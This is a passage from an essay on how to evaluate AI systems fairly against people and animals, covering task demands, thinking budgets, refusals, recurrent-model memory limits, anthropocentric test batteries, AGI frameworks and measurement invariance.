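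Developmental psychologists use the term *task demand* for a difficulty in a test that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they asked each model which of two sentences was more correct. They also compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, which doesn't require it to understand a question. For reasoning problems, they compared having the models write an answer with having them choose one from a list.

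Models generally scored higher with the easier format. Hu and Frank call this difference the *demand gap*, and it was usually larger in smaller models. It also shrank during one model's training. A hard format can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the reasoning tasks. A model that can write the answers to 10% of the problems, and picks at random between two options on the rest, will score 55% on the multiple-choice version. A model that can write 90% of the answers will score 95%. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the scale on which the ability, context and difficulty terms of an item response model add up. On that scale, guessing alone would shrink the gap from 2.4 to 0.7. Guessing can't explain the grammar result this way, because both formats there offered two options.

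When Jang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they tested, to rate sentences, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's. When they instead used the probabilities it gave to the sentences, the correlation was at least 0.72. Lappin attributes the low figure to the model's lack of training in following prompts. Asking a model questions therefore favours models with such training. Reading probabilities removes that advantage, but testers can do it only with models whose developers make the probabilities available, and they can't do it with people.

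Hu and Frank's grammar test was in English, but they cite a study by Hu and Levy that found a similar gap between prompts and probabilities in Chinese. Translating a test also changes its tokens. The Turkish word *evlerinizden* means "from your houses", and a tokeniser may keep it whole or split it into several parts. A model that does worse on the Turkish version of a test may have learned less Turkish, or its tokeniser may suit Turkish badly.

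Models can also misunderstand what a test requires. In an *n-back* test, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* steps earlier. When GPT-3.5 did worse at two and three steps than at one, one group of researchers concluded that it had a limited working memory, as people do. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2025) tested a range of open models and found that low scores came at least partly from models failing to understand the task or to keep following its rules.

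Unequal preparation affects test results even when the instructions are clear. Some developers train their models on the kinds of problem that appear in well-known tests, without using the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating.

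### Thinking time and refusals

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it can't solve many problems that need a long series of steps. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and a record to work from, much as pen and paper help a person with a long sum. Many recent models can do this before they answer, and testers can limit how many tokens the models use.

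Extended thinking can change a model's score substantially. On the hardest questions about plausible sentences with six levels of nesting, Madhusudan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.0% without extended thinking and 58.8% with it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) had argued that there was no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how language models handle such sentences. The Claude result is evidence against this, at least for models that can write out their reasoning. But on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one level of nesting, extended thinking lowered Claude's score from 95.0% to 82.5%. In some of the reasoning the researchers examined, models reached the right answer and then rejected it.

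A limit on tokens affects some models more than others. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 needed 3,498 tokens to reach the right answer and Claude 601, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped only DeepSeek. Some experimental models reason by repeating an internal computation before each token instead of writing their reasoning down. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, gave one of these models a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars and tested whether it could identify which of the two was too big. With a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct "glow sticks". A tester who counted only written tokens would have missed the extra computation.

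Refusals can lower a model's score, just as a lack of interest in the reward can lower an animal's. One test sentence, on which DeepSeek spent 3,498 tokens, implied that a teacher had read a mailman his rights. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that nobody in the sentence had directly done so, and Madhusudan and colleagues treat this as a refusal to report an odd but correct reading. Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that declines 10% of the questions and gets 90% of the others right would score 81%, below a model that tries everything and gets 85% right. If testers report refusals separately, readers can see that the first model did better on the questions it attempted, though it may have declined the ones it found hardest.

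### Reading a text once or twice

Recurrent and state-space models keep a running summary of what they have read. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, compared such models with transformers on six tasks in which the model answers questions about a text in its prompt. Repeating the text and the question before the model answered raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across 16 recurrent models. The table shows three models of about the same size, trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. Mamba is a state-space model, and Based is a recurrent model designed to keep a larger summary.

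| Model | Text given once | Text given twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% |
| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% |

When given the text twice, Mamba scored almost as high as the transformer did when given it once, and Based scored higher. But the transformer also improved when given the text twice, so with repetition for both models, Mamba's deficit narrowed only from 13.1 points to 11.3.

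A fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Suppose a text gives each of 1,000 people a one-digit code, and a question at the end asks for one person's code. There are 10^1,000 possible lists of codes. If two different lists produced the same summary, the model would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. The summary therefore needs at least 10^1,000 possible states, or about 3,322 bits. A list twice as long needs twice as many bits, and any fixed-size summary eventually becomes too small. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping a record of every token, so its memory grows with the text.

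A second reading helps because the model has already seen the question and can pick out the relevant information. Arora and colleagues analyse a task in which the model reads two sets of numbers and finds those that appear in both. If the first set has 1,000 members and the second has four, a model that reads them once has to store all 1,000 numbers. On a second reading, it can store just the four and check the 1,000 against them. The transformer probably benefits for a related reason, since it also processes text from left to right and so first reads it before seeing the question.

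These results suggest that part of the original gap came from the test's design, which put the question after the text. The rest looks like a real limitation of the recurrent models. Mamba's accuracy in extracting facts from one set of documents fell from 55.4% to 21.0% as the text grew from 512 tokens to about 2,000, while the transformer's fell only from 85.6% to 79.7%. The measured gap was therefore about 30 points with short texts and about 59 with long ones. The limitation is specific to recall, because the architectures performed similarly on average on general language tasks with short texts.

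The calculation gives the least memory that any such model needs, so it does not show that Mamba had filled its memory at 2,000 tokens. A trained model may lose facts well before its memory is full because it has not learned what to keep. Better training or a larger summary might therefore close some of the remaining gap.

One could also argue for giving both models the same amount of time instead of the same number of readings. Based can process a prompt of about 33,000 tokens twice in about a twelfth of the time a fast transformer implementation needs to process it once. It has no such advantage at 2,000 tokens, and the texts in the table were even shorter, so matching the time would have helped recurrent models on long documents but not on these texts.

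### When a limitation is external to a capability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of overlooking that a model may have failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They distinguish three kinds of cause: the task demand that Hu and Frank studied, a limit on computation such as a small thinking budget, and interference inside the model, where one process disrupts another that would have found the right answer.

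Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability. The question that Hu and Frank asked their models meets both conditions, since saying which sentence is more grammatical is a different skill from using grammar correctly. Millière and Rathkopf also suggest treating a demand as external if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds.

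Tokenisation passes these checks in one case and fails them in another. GPT-3.5 could already add long numbers, and did so reliably when they were written with commas, so the way it split numbers into tokens was external to its ability to add. In the six-digit experiment, the tokens had prevented the model from learning how numbers work, so there was no hidden ability that a better prompt could reveal.

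Whether a test demand is external to the ability being measured can also depend on how the tester names that ability. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC becomes ABE, and the test-taker has to change MNO in the same way. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models could match or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. The counting is arguably external if the test is meant to measure analogy, but it is part of the ability if the claim is that the model can solve letter puzzles in any alphabet. Similarly, a small memory is external to the ability to draw conclusions from facts, but not to recall.

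This makes Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence hard to apply. They define it as the capacity to succeed under fair conditions, meaning conditions in which auxiliary factors don't get in the way, so a tester has to decide which factors are auxiliary before knowing whether the conditions are fair. Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In small transformers trained on a form of addition, for example, researchers found a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. One could object that an ability so easily disrupted is merely fragile, but Millière and Rathkopf reply that the method exists and that researchers can isolate it. However, capability here means being able to do a task reliably, and the system can't yet do that if no prompt or setting lets the method determine the answer. In that case, the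 finding would be better evidence of what the system could do after more training.

Bitterman's experiments could never show that a goldfish would fail under every possible condition, but knowing a model's architecture can show that it will fail whatever the wording or reward. The calculation about the 1,000 codes shows this for a model with a summary of fewer than 3,322 bits, if it reads the list once and the question comes last. Only changing those conditions or the system itself would help.

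### A bare model or a whole system

Tools and other parts of the harness can matter more than any of the conditions above, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in two harnesses showed. Testers therefore have to decide whether to compare models in the same plain harness or complete systems with their usual tools.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that AI systems are not unusual in having separate parts, since the human brain also has parts with different but connected functions.

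They acknowledge that if a better harness raises the score, the same model seems to have become more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that tools can change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests searching rather than memory if the system can look the answer up. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools, instructions and answer format as the AI system. This removes obvious unfairness, but the same tool may not help both sides equally. Running code could make up for a model's unreliable counting, but it would do little for a person who can't program.

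For someone choosing a product, it makes sense to test the whole system, because that is what they will use. Comparing architectures is harder because a common harness may suit one of them better, as the standard matching task suited monkeys better than pigeons. Building the best harness for each avoids this, but then the result also depends on how much work went into each harness. For example, a recurrent model that could search the original document would no longer have to hold the whole text in its summary. The system might then match a transformer on Arora's tasks, although the model itself would still lose most of the text.

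## Tests built around human abilities

Even when two systems get the same tools, time and instructions, the choice of tasks can favour one of them. Most tests of general capability use *anthropocentric tasks*, which people choose or design around human abilities and ways of solving problems. Scores on these tasks can mislead because a system gets no credit for abilities that humans lack. They can also mislead because readers tend to assume that the system found its correct answers as a person would.

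### Ranking animals by their likeness to people

Some birds that store food, such as Clark's nutcracker, can remember more than 100 hiding places after several months, far more than an average person could. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) use such cases to argue that comparative psychologists overrate skills that resemble human ones. They say researchers often treat human cognition as both the standard and the maximum, and rate other species by how closely they match it. They point out that no physiologist would use human digestion as the reference point for describing digestion in other animals.

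To test whether animals understand pointing, many experimenters hide food, point to the place and watch whether the animal goes there. Dogs are good at this, but apes do not reliably follow the gesture unless they have had a lot of intense experience with people. Bräuer and colleagues do not find this surprising, because wild apes rarely inform each other about things around them, and an ape that competes for food has little reason to reveal where the food is. A ranking based on pointing would place dogs above apes largely because dogs have adapted to life with people.

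The experimental situation can also make an ability seem absent. Chimpanzees that had to beg for food from humans showed little sign of knowing what the humans could see, but when two chimpanzees competed for food, they took account of what their rival could see.

Bräuer and colleagues also reject the idea that an animal good at one mental skill will be good at others, as seems to be the case in people. Dogs communicate with humans better than any other species does, but are unremarkable at physical problems, and wolves are better at using physical cues to find hidden food. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but do not stand out among birds at learning from each other. Chimpanzees live in complex, changing groups but are worse than semi-solitary orangutans at holding back an impulse.

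Animals can outperform people even on tasks that look like tests of human reasoning. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize lies behind one of three doors. After the player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three. Pigeons that played a version of this game learned to switch on nearly every trial. People tended towards *probability matching*, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Someone who switches on two thirds of trials wins only about 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9). People may match probabilities because they keep looking for a strategy that wins every time.

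Bräuer and colleagues accept that some skills go together, but they picked these examples to make a point, so the examples cannot show how often that happens. Still, a species that is strong in one area and weak in another will move up or down the ranking as the tester changes the mix of tasks.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

A large comparison of apes and children shows how much the mix of tasks in a test can matter. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of human intelligence. One is that humans have more general intelligence than apes, in which case children would do better at everything. The other is that humans have special skills for learning from other people, in which case young children would do better only on social tasks.

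Researchers assembled the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks. Ten concern the physical world, such as following food as it moves between cups, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to reach a reward. The other six are social, such as copying a solution, following a person's gaze and working out what a person is trying to do. The participants were 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries and a care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

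| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% correct | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues took these results as evidence that humans have special social skills. They also warned that the percentages mean little, because guessing would be right half the time on some tasks, a third of the time on others and never on the rest. Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but children were better at tracking a reward that moved inside a container, while chimpanzees were better at tracking it when the cups changed places, combining two amounts and using a tool.

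A single overall score would depend on how many tasks of each kind the battery contained. Children and chimpanzees tie if only the physical tasks count. The children lead by about 15 percentage points if all 16 tasks count equally, by about 20 if the two domains count equally, and by almost 40 if only the social tasks count. None of these totals is the correct one, because the results don't determine how much a social task should count.

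Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes differed in much more than species. They examined nine studies that reported a human advantage in understanding others, including Herrmann's. In all nine, the groups differed in test location, relevant experience, procedure and how researchers had found the participants. In eight, their ages also did not overlap. Herrmann's children were two and a half and had a parent in the room, while the apes were between 3 and 21 years old and lived in institutions. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about.

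Some of these differences change results. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at a toy that was out of reach but less than 2 metres away, while the apes all walked towards food 6 metres away before gesturing. The researchers concluded that only humans had the social understanding to point from a distance. But when Leavens and colleagues placed food at about the shorter distance, roughly half of 166 chimpanzees gestured without moving closer. In another of the studies, two apes raised in a human cultural environment followed a point about as well as the children did.

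As precautions, Herrmann's group used participants who had never seen the tests and apes that had grown up in close contact with the people who fed them, and separately measured how comfortable each participant was with new people and objects. The tie on physical tasks is also evidence against a general handicap, since nervous or distracted apes should have done worse on those tasks too. But the social tasks required every participant to understand a human, a member of another species for the apes, so a lack of practice with human gestures could have lowered the apes' social scores alone. The results are therefore good evidence that these apes were worse than these children at reading people, but much weaker evidence about the cause. The physical comparison is also limited, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

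In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most tasks, although none used the stick. The macaques outscored both ape species on the tasks labelled "theory of mind", which are meant to measure an understanding of what others see and want. But an animal can follow someone's gaze by reflex, and it can pass the task about intentions by choosing whichever cup the person's hand was near. Schmitt and colleagues did not conclude that macaques understand minds better than apes do.

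They also suggest that the tasks may have been unsuited to comparing monkeys with apes. Most of the social tasks came from research on how specifically human skills develop in children, and they may have been too hard for both monkeys and apes. Some of the physical tasks may have been too easy. A battery like this can separate humans from other species while hiding differences among the others. This matters because the battery is widely used. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given all or part of it to ten more primate species, including these monkeys, and to four parrot species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also matched the apes.

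### AI frameworks built on human cognition

Two recent frameworks for measuring progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) also start from a list of human abilities. Google DeepMind's, by Burnell and colleagues, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

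A tester would give tasks for each faculty to the AI system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. If it falls below the median in even one faculty, it has a significant weakness. If it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample on any of them. The framework is still a plan, and the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

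A percentile shows where a system ranks among people, but it gives little information once the system outperforms all of them. A system that remembers slightly more than everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that remembers a million times more.

The second framework is older and already has scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in them. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

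| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

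The total of 57 is for a 2025 model, and newer models may score quite differently. The score in each domain is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have scored higher there, although it solved longstanding open problems.

Equal weights are a choice, as they were for the primate battery. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but adding up the points still lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes penalising uneven profiles with a generalised mean. For ten domain scores *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, this is

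M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the ordinary average when *p* = 1, and lower values of *p* give the weakest domains more weight. GPT-5's average of 57% falls to 49% at *p* = 1/2 and approaches zero as *p* does, because one of its ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of *p* gives GPT-5 about 24%.

The reason for the penalty also comes from human psychology. In people, a severe deficit in one domain usually impairs many others, because the abilities depend on each other. A person who could not form new long-term memories would struggle to learn mathematics. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite a zero for storing memories, because it had learned mathematics in training. The deficit would still matter in a job that required it to learn from one week to the next. The size of the penalty should therefore depend on how the weakness affects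 the AI system, and human data cannot establish that.

The main argument for both frameworks is that AGI is by definition a comparison with humans. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with all the cognitive abilities of people would be a historic milestone and allow new kinds of assistants, teaching and scientific tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for drawing on a century of test construction and for specifying which humans serve as the reference. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

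The defence works for the claim that AI has reached human level, because that claim concerns only abilities that people have, but not for the broader claim that one system is more capable than another. Two AI systems could have identical human-based profiles even if only one can interpret lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have abilities outside their list, including lidar perception and generating images directly, and expect later versions of the framework to add more. They have already added text perception as a separate ability, because language models receive text directly as tokens, whereas people read it by sight or touch.

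Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on language models must start from human abilities, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They recommend using each human ability as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that a system must meet. For example, a tester might start from human memory and then find that describing how a model keeps information requires different categories.

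### Correct answers by another route

Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers, answering by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 AI conference talk, that observers first suspected the trainer of signalling the answers. But Hans succeeded when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

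The psychologist Oscar Pfungst solved the puzzle in 1907 by changing who asked the questions and what Hans could see. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been watching for a slight, involuntary change in the questioner's expression, and he stopped tapping when he saw it. Hans could still detect the change when Pfungst tried to suppress it in his own face.

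| Condition | Expected if Hans calculated | Expected if Hans read faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer absent, questioner knows the answer | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Questioner does not know the answer | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hans cannot see the questioner's face | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing the trainer ruled out deliberate fraud, but Hans would have passed that test whether he calculated or read faces. Pfungst's controls worked because the two explanations predicted different results under them.

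Psychologists are just as suspicious of claims about human infants. A 2007 study reported that babies who had watched a puppet show preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the second group's changes to the show might have made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that AI research needs more of this back-and-forth.

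Mitchell's own group looked for other explanations for high scores on the first ARC test, which uses puzzles with coloured grids. François Chollet, who designed the test and has also proposed a formal measure of intelligence, based the puzzles on concepts that people have from early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He intended the test to compare AI and humans fairly. In late 2024 a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

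The group used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles that each concern one concept, such as inside and outside. They tested people, o3 and two other leading 2025 models, one Claude and one Gemini. Each had to produce the answer grid and state the rule behind it. When the grid was right, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time for the models and about 90% for people.

In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that did not fit the examples or one that fitted them without using the intended concept. One puzzle depended on whether shapes were horizontal or vertical. o3's rule left this out and did not fit the examples, but it happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule used the numbers that stood for the colours. It fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. No person could have found this rule, because people saw colours instead of numbers.

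A system may state a rule other than the one it used, so Mitchell's group compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced. The two nearly always matched, even when both were wrong. When the models received pictures instead of numbers, they solved few puzzles, but they sometimes stated the correct rule and failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy alone would overrate the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as numbers and underrate it when they were given as pictures.

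AI systems have improved on the ARC tests since then, and the best now score above 90% on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. A rule that works by luck is less likely to get a player through every level of an ARC-AGI-3 game than to solve a single grid. But the scores do not show which concepts the newer models use, and the 70% figure may not apply to them. To find out, testers would have to ask the newer models for their rules as well.

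The dispute over altered alphabets concerns older models, namely GPT-3 from 2020 and some later GPT models. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat people on three of four sets of analogy problems and came close on the fourth. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet and also tried replacing letters with symbols such as % and &. Neither change should matter to someone who can reason by analogy. In the rearranged alphabet x, a, m, q, b, t, r, k, for example, changing "x a m" to "x a q" moves the last letter one place along, so "b t r" should change to "b t k".

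People did about as well on these problems as on the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. In most cases, the same thing happened with altered number puzzles and story analogies. These results suggest that the models' success had depended partly on how familiar the original problems were. The objection by Webb and colleagues, that the altered alphabets require counting, offers another explanation for the letter results, but it does not apply to the stories, which involve no alphabet. A tester could check this explanation with a baseline task of the kind that Bastos and Taylor recommend for animals, by asking only which letter comes after r. If a model answers correctly but still fails the analogy, counting does not explain the failure.

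### When critics demand a human method

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model lacks a real ability because it works differently from a person, even when it performs as well or better. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. A model that adds numbers with a general method no person uses can still add, and it may do so more reliably than people.

Millière and Rathkopf see this mistake in a debate about grammar. Language models can judge which sentences are grammatical about as well as people can, but many linguists deny that this shows real knowledge of grammar, because the models are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. If knowledge of grammar requires the mental mechanisms that linguists attribute to humans, no test result could show that a model has it. They also cite evidence that models represent the nested structure of sentences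 internally, though not in the way linguistic theories describe.

In animal research, using a different process from humans is not a reason to deny that an animal has an ability. Bats can map their surroundings using echoes instead of sight, and pigeons recognise objects at different angles by a process that is different from the human one and more efficient.

The bat example comes from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he also argues that critics often compare AI with an idealised human, an error he calls *anthropofabulation*. Critics who accept the common-sense picture of human thought as rational, self-aware and independent of outside help hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. In the puzzle about three doors, for example, an ideal reasoner would always switch, but real people do not always do so.

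Buckner wrote mainly about the image-recognition and game-playing networks of the late 2010s, which critics said needed far more examples than people do. A standard training set held 14 million labelled images, whereas an infant seems to learn about a new toy from one encounter. Buckner estimates that ten minutes with a toy could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images per second, so the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views in that time, and the brain replays and recombines experiences during sleep.

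That correction narrows the gap, but probably by less than the numbers suggest, because thousands of views of one toy contain less information than thousands of pictures of different objects. Buckner also admits it is hard to decide which features of human learning should count. The comparison can't be settled until someone specifies what an example is.

Critics also complained that nobody can tell why a network made a decision. Buckner replies that people often infer the reasons for their own behaviour afterwards, and may not identify the real cause. The same problem affects ConceptARC, since people's stated rules are an imperfect guide to how they solved a puzzle. That study at least scored its human participants, who stated the intended rule about 90% of the time.

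A similar double standard appears in research on apes. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers would not call apes' local customs culture without proof that apes learn them through imitation or teaching, but asked for no such proof about people.

The simplest safeguard is to test real people, as Burnell and colleagues propose. They criticise earlier frameworks, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. If a score of 100 means solving every task, many well-educated adults might fall short of it, so it matters a great deal how well the human baseline represents people.

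### When a different route matters

A difference in method matters if it leads to different answers in cases the tester cares about. If two methods agree on every question in a test, adding more questions of the same kind will not distinguish them, so the tester needs a case where they disagree. Pfungst found one by using questioners who did not know the answer. For a model that seems to rely on the numbers behind the colours in ConceptARC, the tester could assign different numbers to the same colours. A rule about horizontal and vertical shapes would still work, but a rule about the numbers would probably fail.

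Millière and Rathkopf apply the same standard to addition, where the model must have learned a robust method that generalises. A model that has only memorised many sums will fail on new ones. If a model succeeds on new sums of every relevant length, it meets the standard, however much its method differs from a person's.

Pigeons have learned to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant. According to Bräuer and colleagues, they did as well as experienced human pathologists, including on images they had not seen before. The birds know nothing about cancer. This does not matter for sorting more images of the same kind, but it might if a laboratory began to prepare its samples differently. A pathologist could use medical knowledge to adjust, but the pigeons would have to be tested on the new images to find out whether they could too.

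The range of new cases also affects the verdict on *adversarial examples*, images that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. In one well-known case, a network recognised a panda, but after a change too small for people to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Critics took this as evidence that networks do not really recognise objects. Buckner cites research suggesting that the networks use real patterns that people cannot see and that are reliable on ordinary photographs. The network's method may be as good as a person's or better for sorting holiday pictures, but it could be dangerous in a driverless car, because an attacker could put a sticker on a stop sign that made the car read it as a speed limit.

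Testers can sometimes infer a system's method from its errors. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4, released in 2023, made more mistakes when the correct answer was an uncommon string of words than when it was a common one, although the tasks were otherwise equivalent. That pattern makes sense for a system that learned by predicting text. Testers can also use it to decide where to look for further failures, which they couldn't do with an overall accuracy figure.

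A model may fail a new case even if its original success reflected real ability. The new case may add an unrelated demand, as the altered alphabets may have done by requiring counting. It may also be too hard even for people, who make mistakes in sums when the numbers get long enough. Testers should therefore give the new cases to people as well, as Lewis and Mitchell did. Examining a model's internal workings can help explain a failure, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that a feature researchers find inside a network may contribute little to what the network does.

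If a person and a model get the same score by methods that fail on different cases, the score predicts different things about each. A person who solves the ordinary letter analogies will probably solve the altered ones too, but this was not true of GPT-3. This is one way a test can lack measurement invariance.

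## Whether a test measures the same thing in humans and in AI

A mathematics test with long word problems may give a non-native speaker a lower score than a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics. A test without this fault has *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, take the formal definition from a 1993 paper by William Meredith. In simplified notation, it is

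P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

where the bar means "given". If we already know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our prediction of the score. The two groups don't have to score equally. If models are more able than people, they should get higher scores. Invariance fails when a person and a model of the same ability can expect different ones.

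### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually check for invariance with factor analysis. They write the score on item *i* as

scoreᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

The loading, λᵢ, is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The intercept, αᵢ, is the expected score at an ability of zero. Researchers estimate both numbers for each group and see how far they match:

| Level | What has to match | What one can then compare |
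|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which ability | Whether abilities have the same structure in both groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences in ability within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average abilities |

Suppose that each unit of ability adds 10 points to a mathematics score for both people and models, but the intercept is 40 for people and 55 for models because all the models saw some of the questions in training. A person and a model who both have an ability of 2 would score 60 and 75. The test has metric but not scalar invariance, so it can't show whether a model is better at mathematics than the average person. It can still show how much a model improved over its predecessor. A gain of 10 points is one unit of ability, the same as the difference between two people who score 10 points apart. If the loading for models were 5,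 the same gain would be two units, and score differences between models could no longer be compared directly with those between people.

Meredith's definition is stricter than all three levels, because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, including the spread of the errors.

### Equal totals from different questions

When test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of success on a particular item, psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, or DIF. It can be present even when the groups have the same total score. Suppose a test has diagram questions, with a difficulty of −1 for people and 1 for models, and calculations, with the difficulties reversed. For a person and a model who both have an ability of 0, the item response formula with *a* = 1 gives:

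| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a diagram question | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of success on a calculation | 27% | 73% |
| Expected score with 10 of each | 10 out of 20 | 10 out of 20 |
| Expected score with 15 diagrams and 5 calculations | 12.3 out of 20 | 7.7 out of 20 |

The tie depends on the mix of questions, as the tie between children and chimpanzees did.

DIF methods can only detect items that are unusually hard or easy for one group compared with the rest of the test. If every question were one unit harder for models, the scores would look exactly as they would if models had one unit less ability. Bitterman faced the same identification problem with his goldfish. We also can't tell from the scores in the table whether the diagrams are unfair to models or the calculations are unfair to people, because that depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

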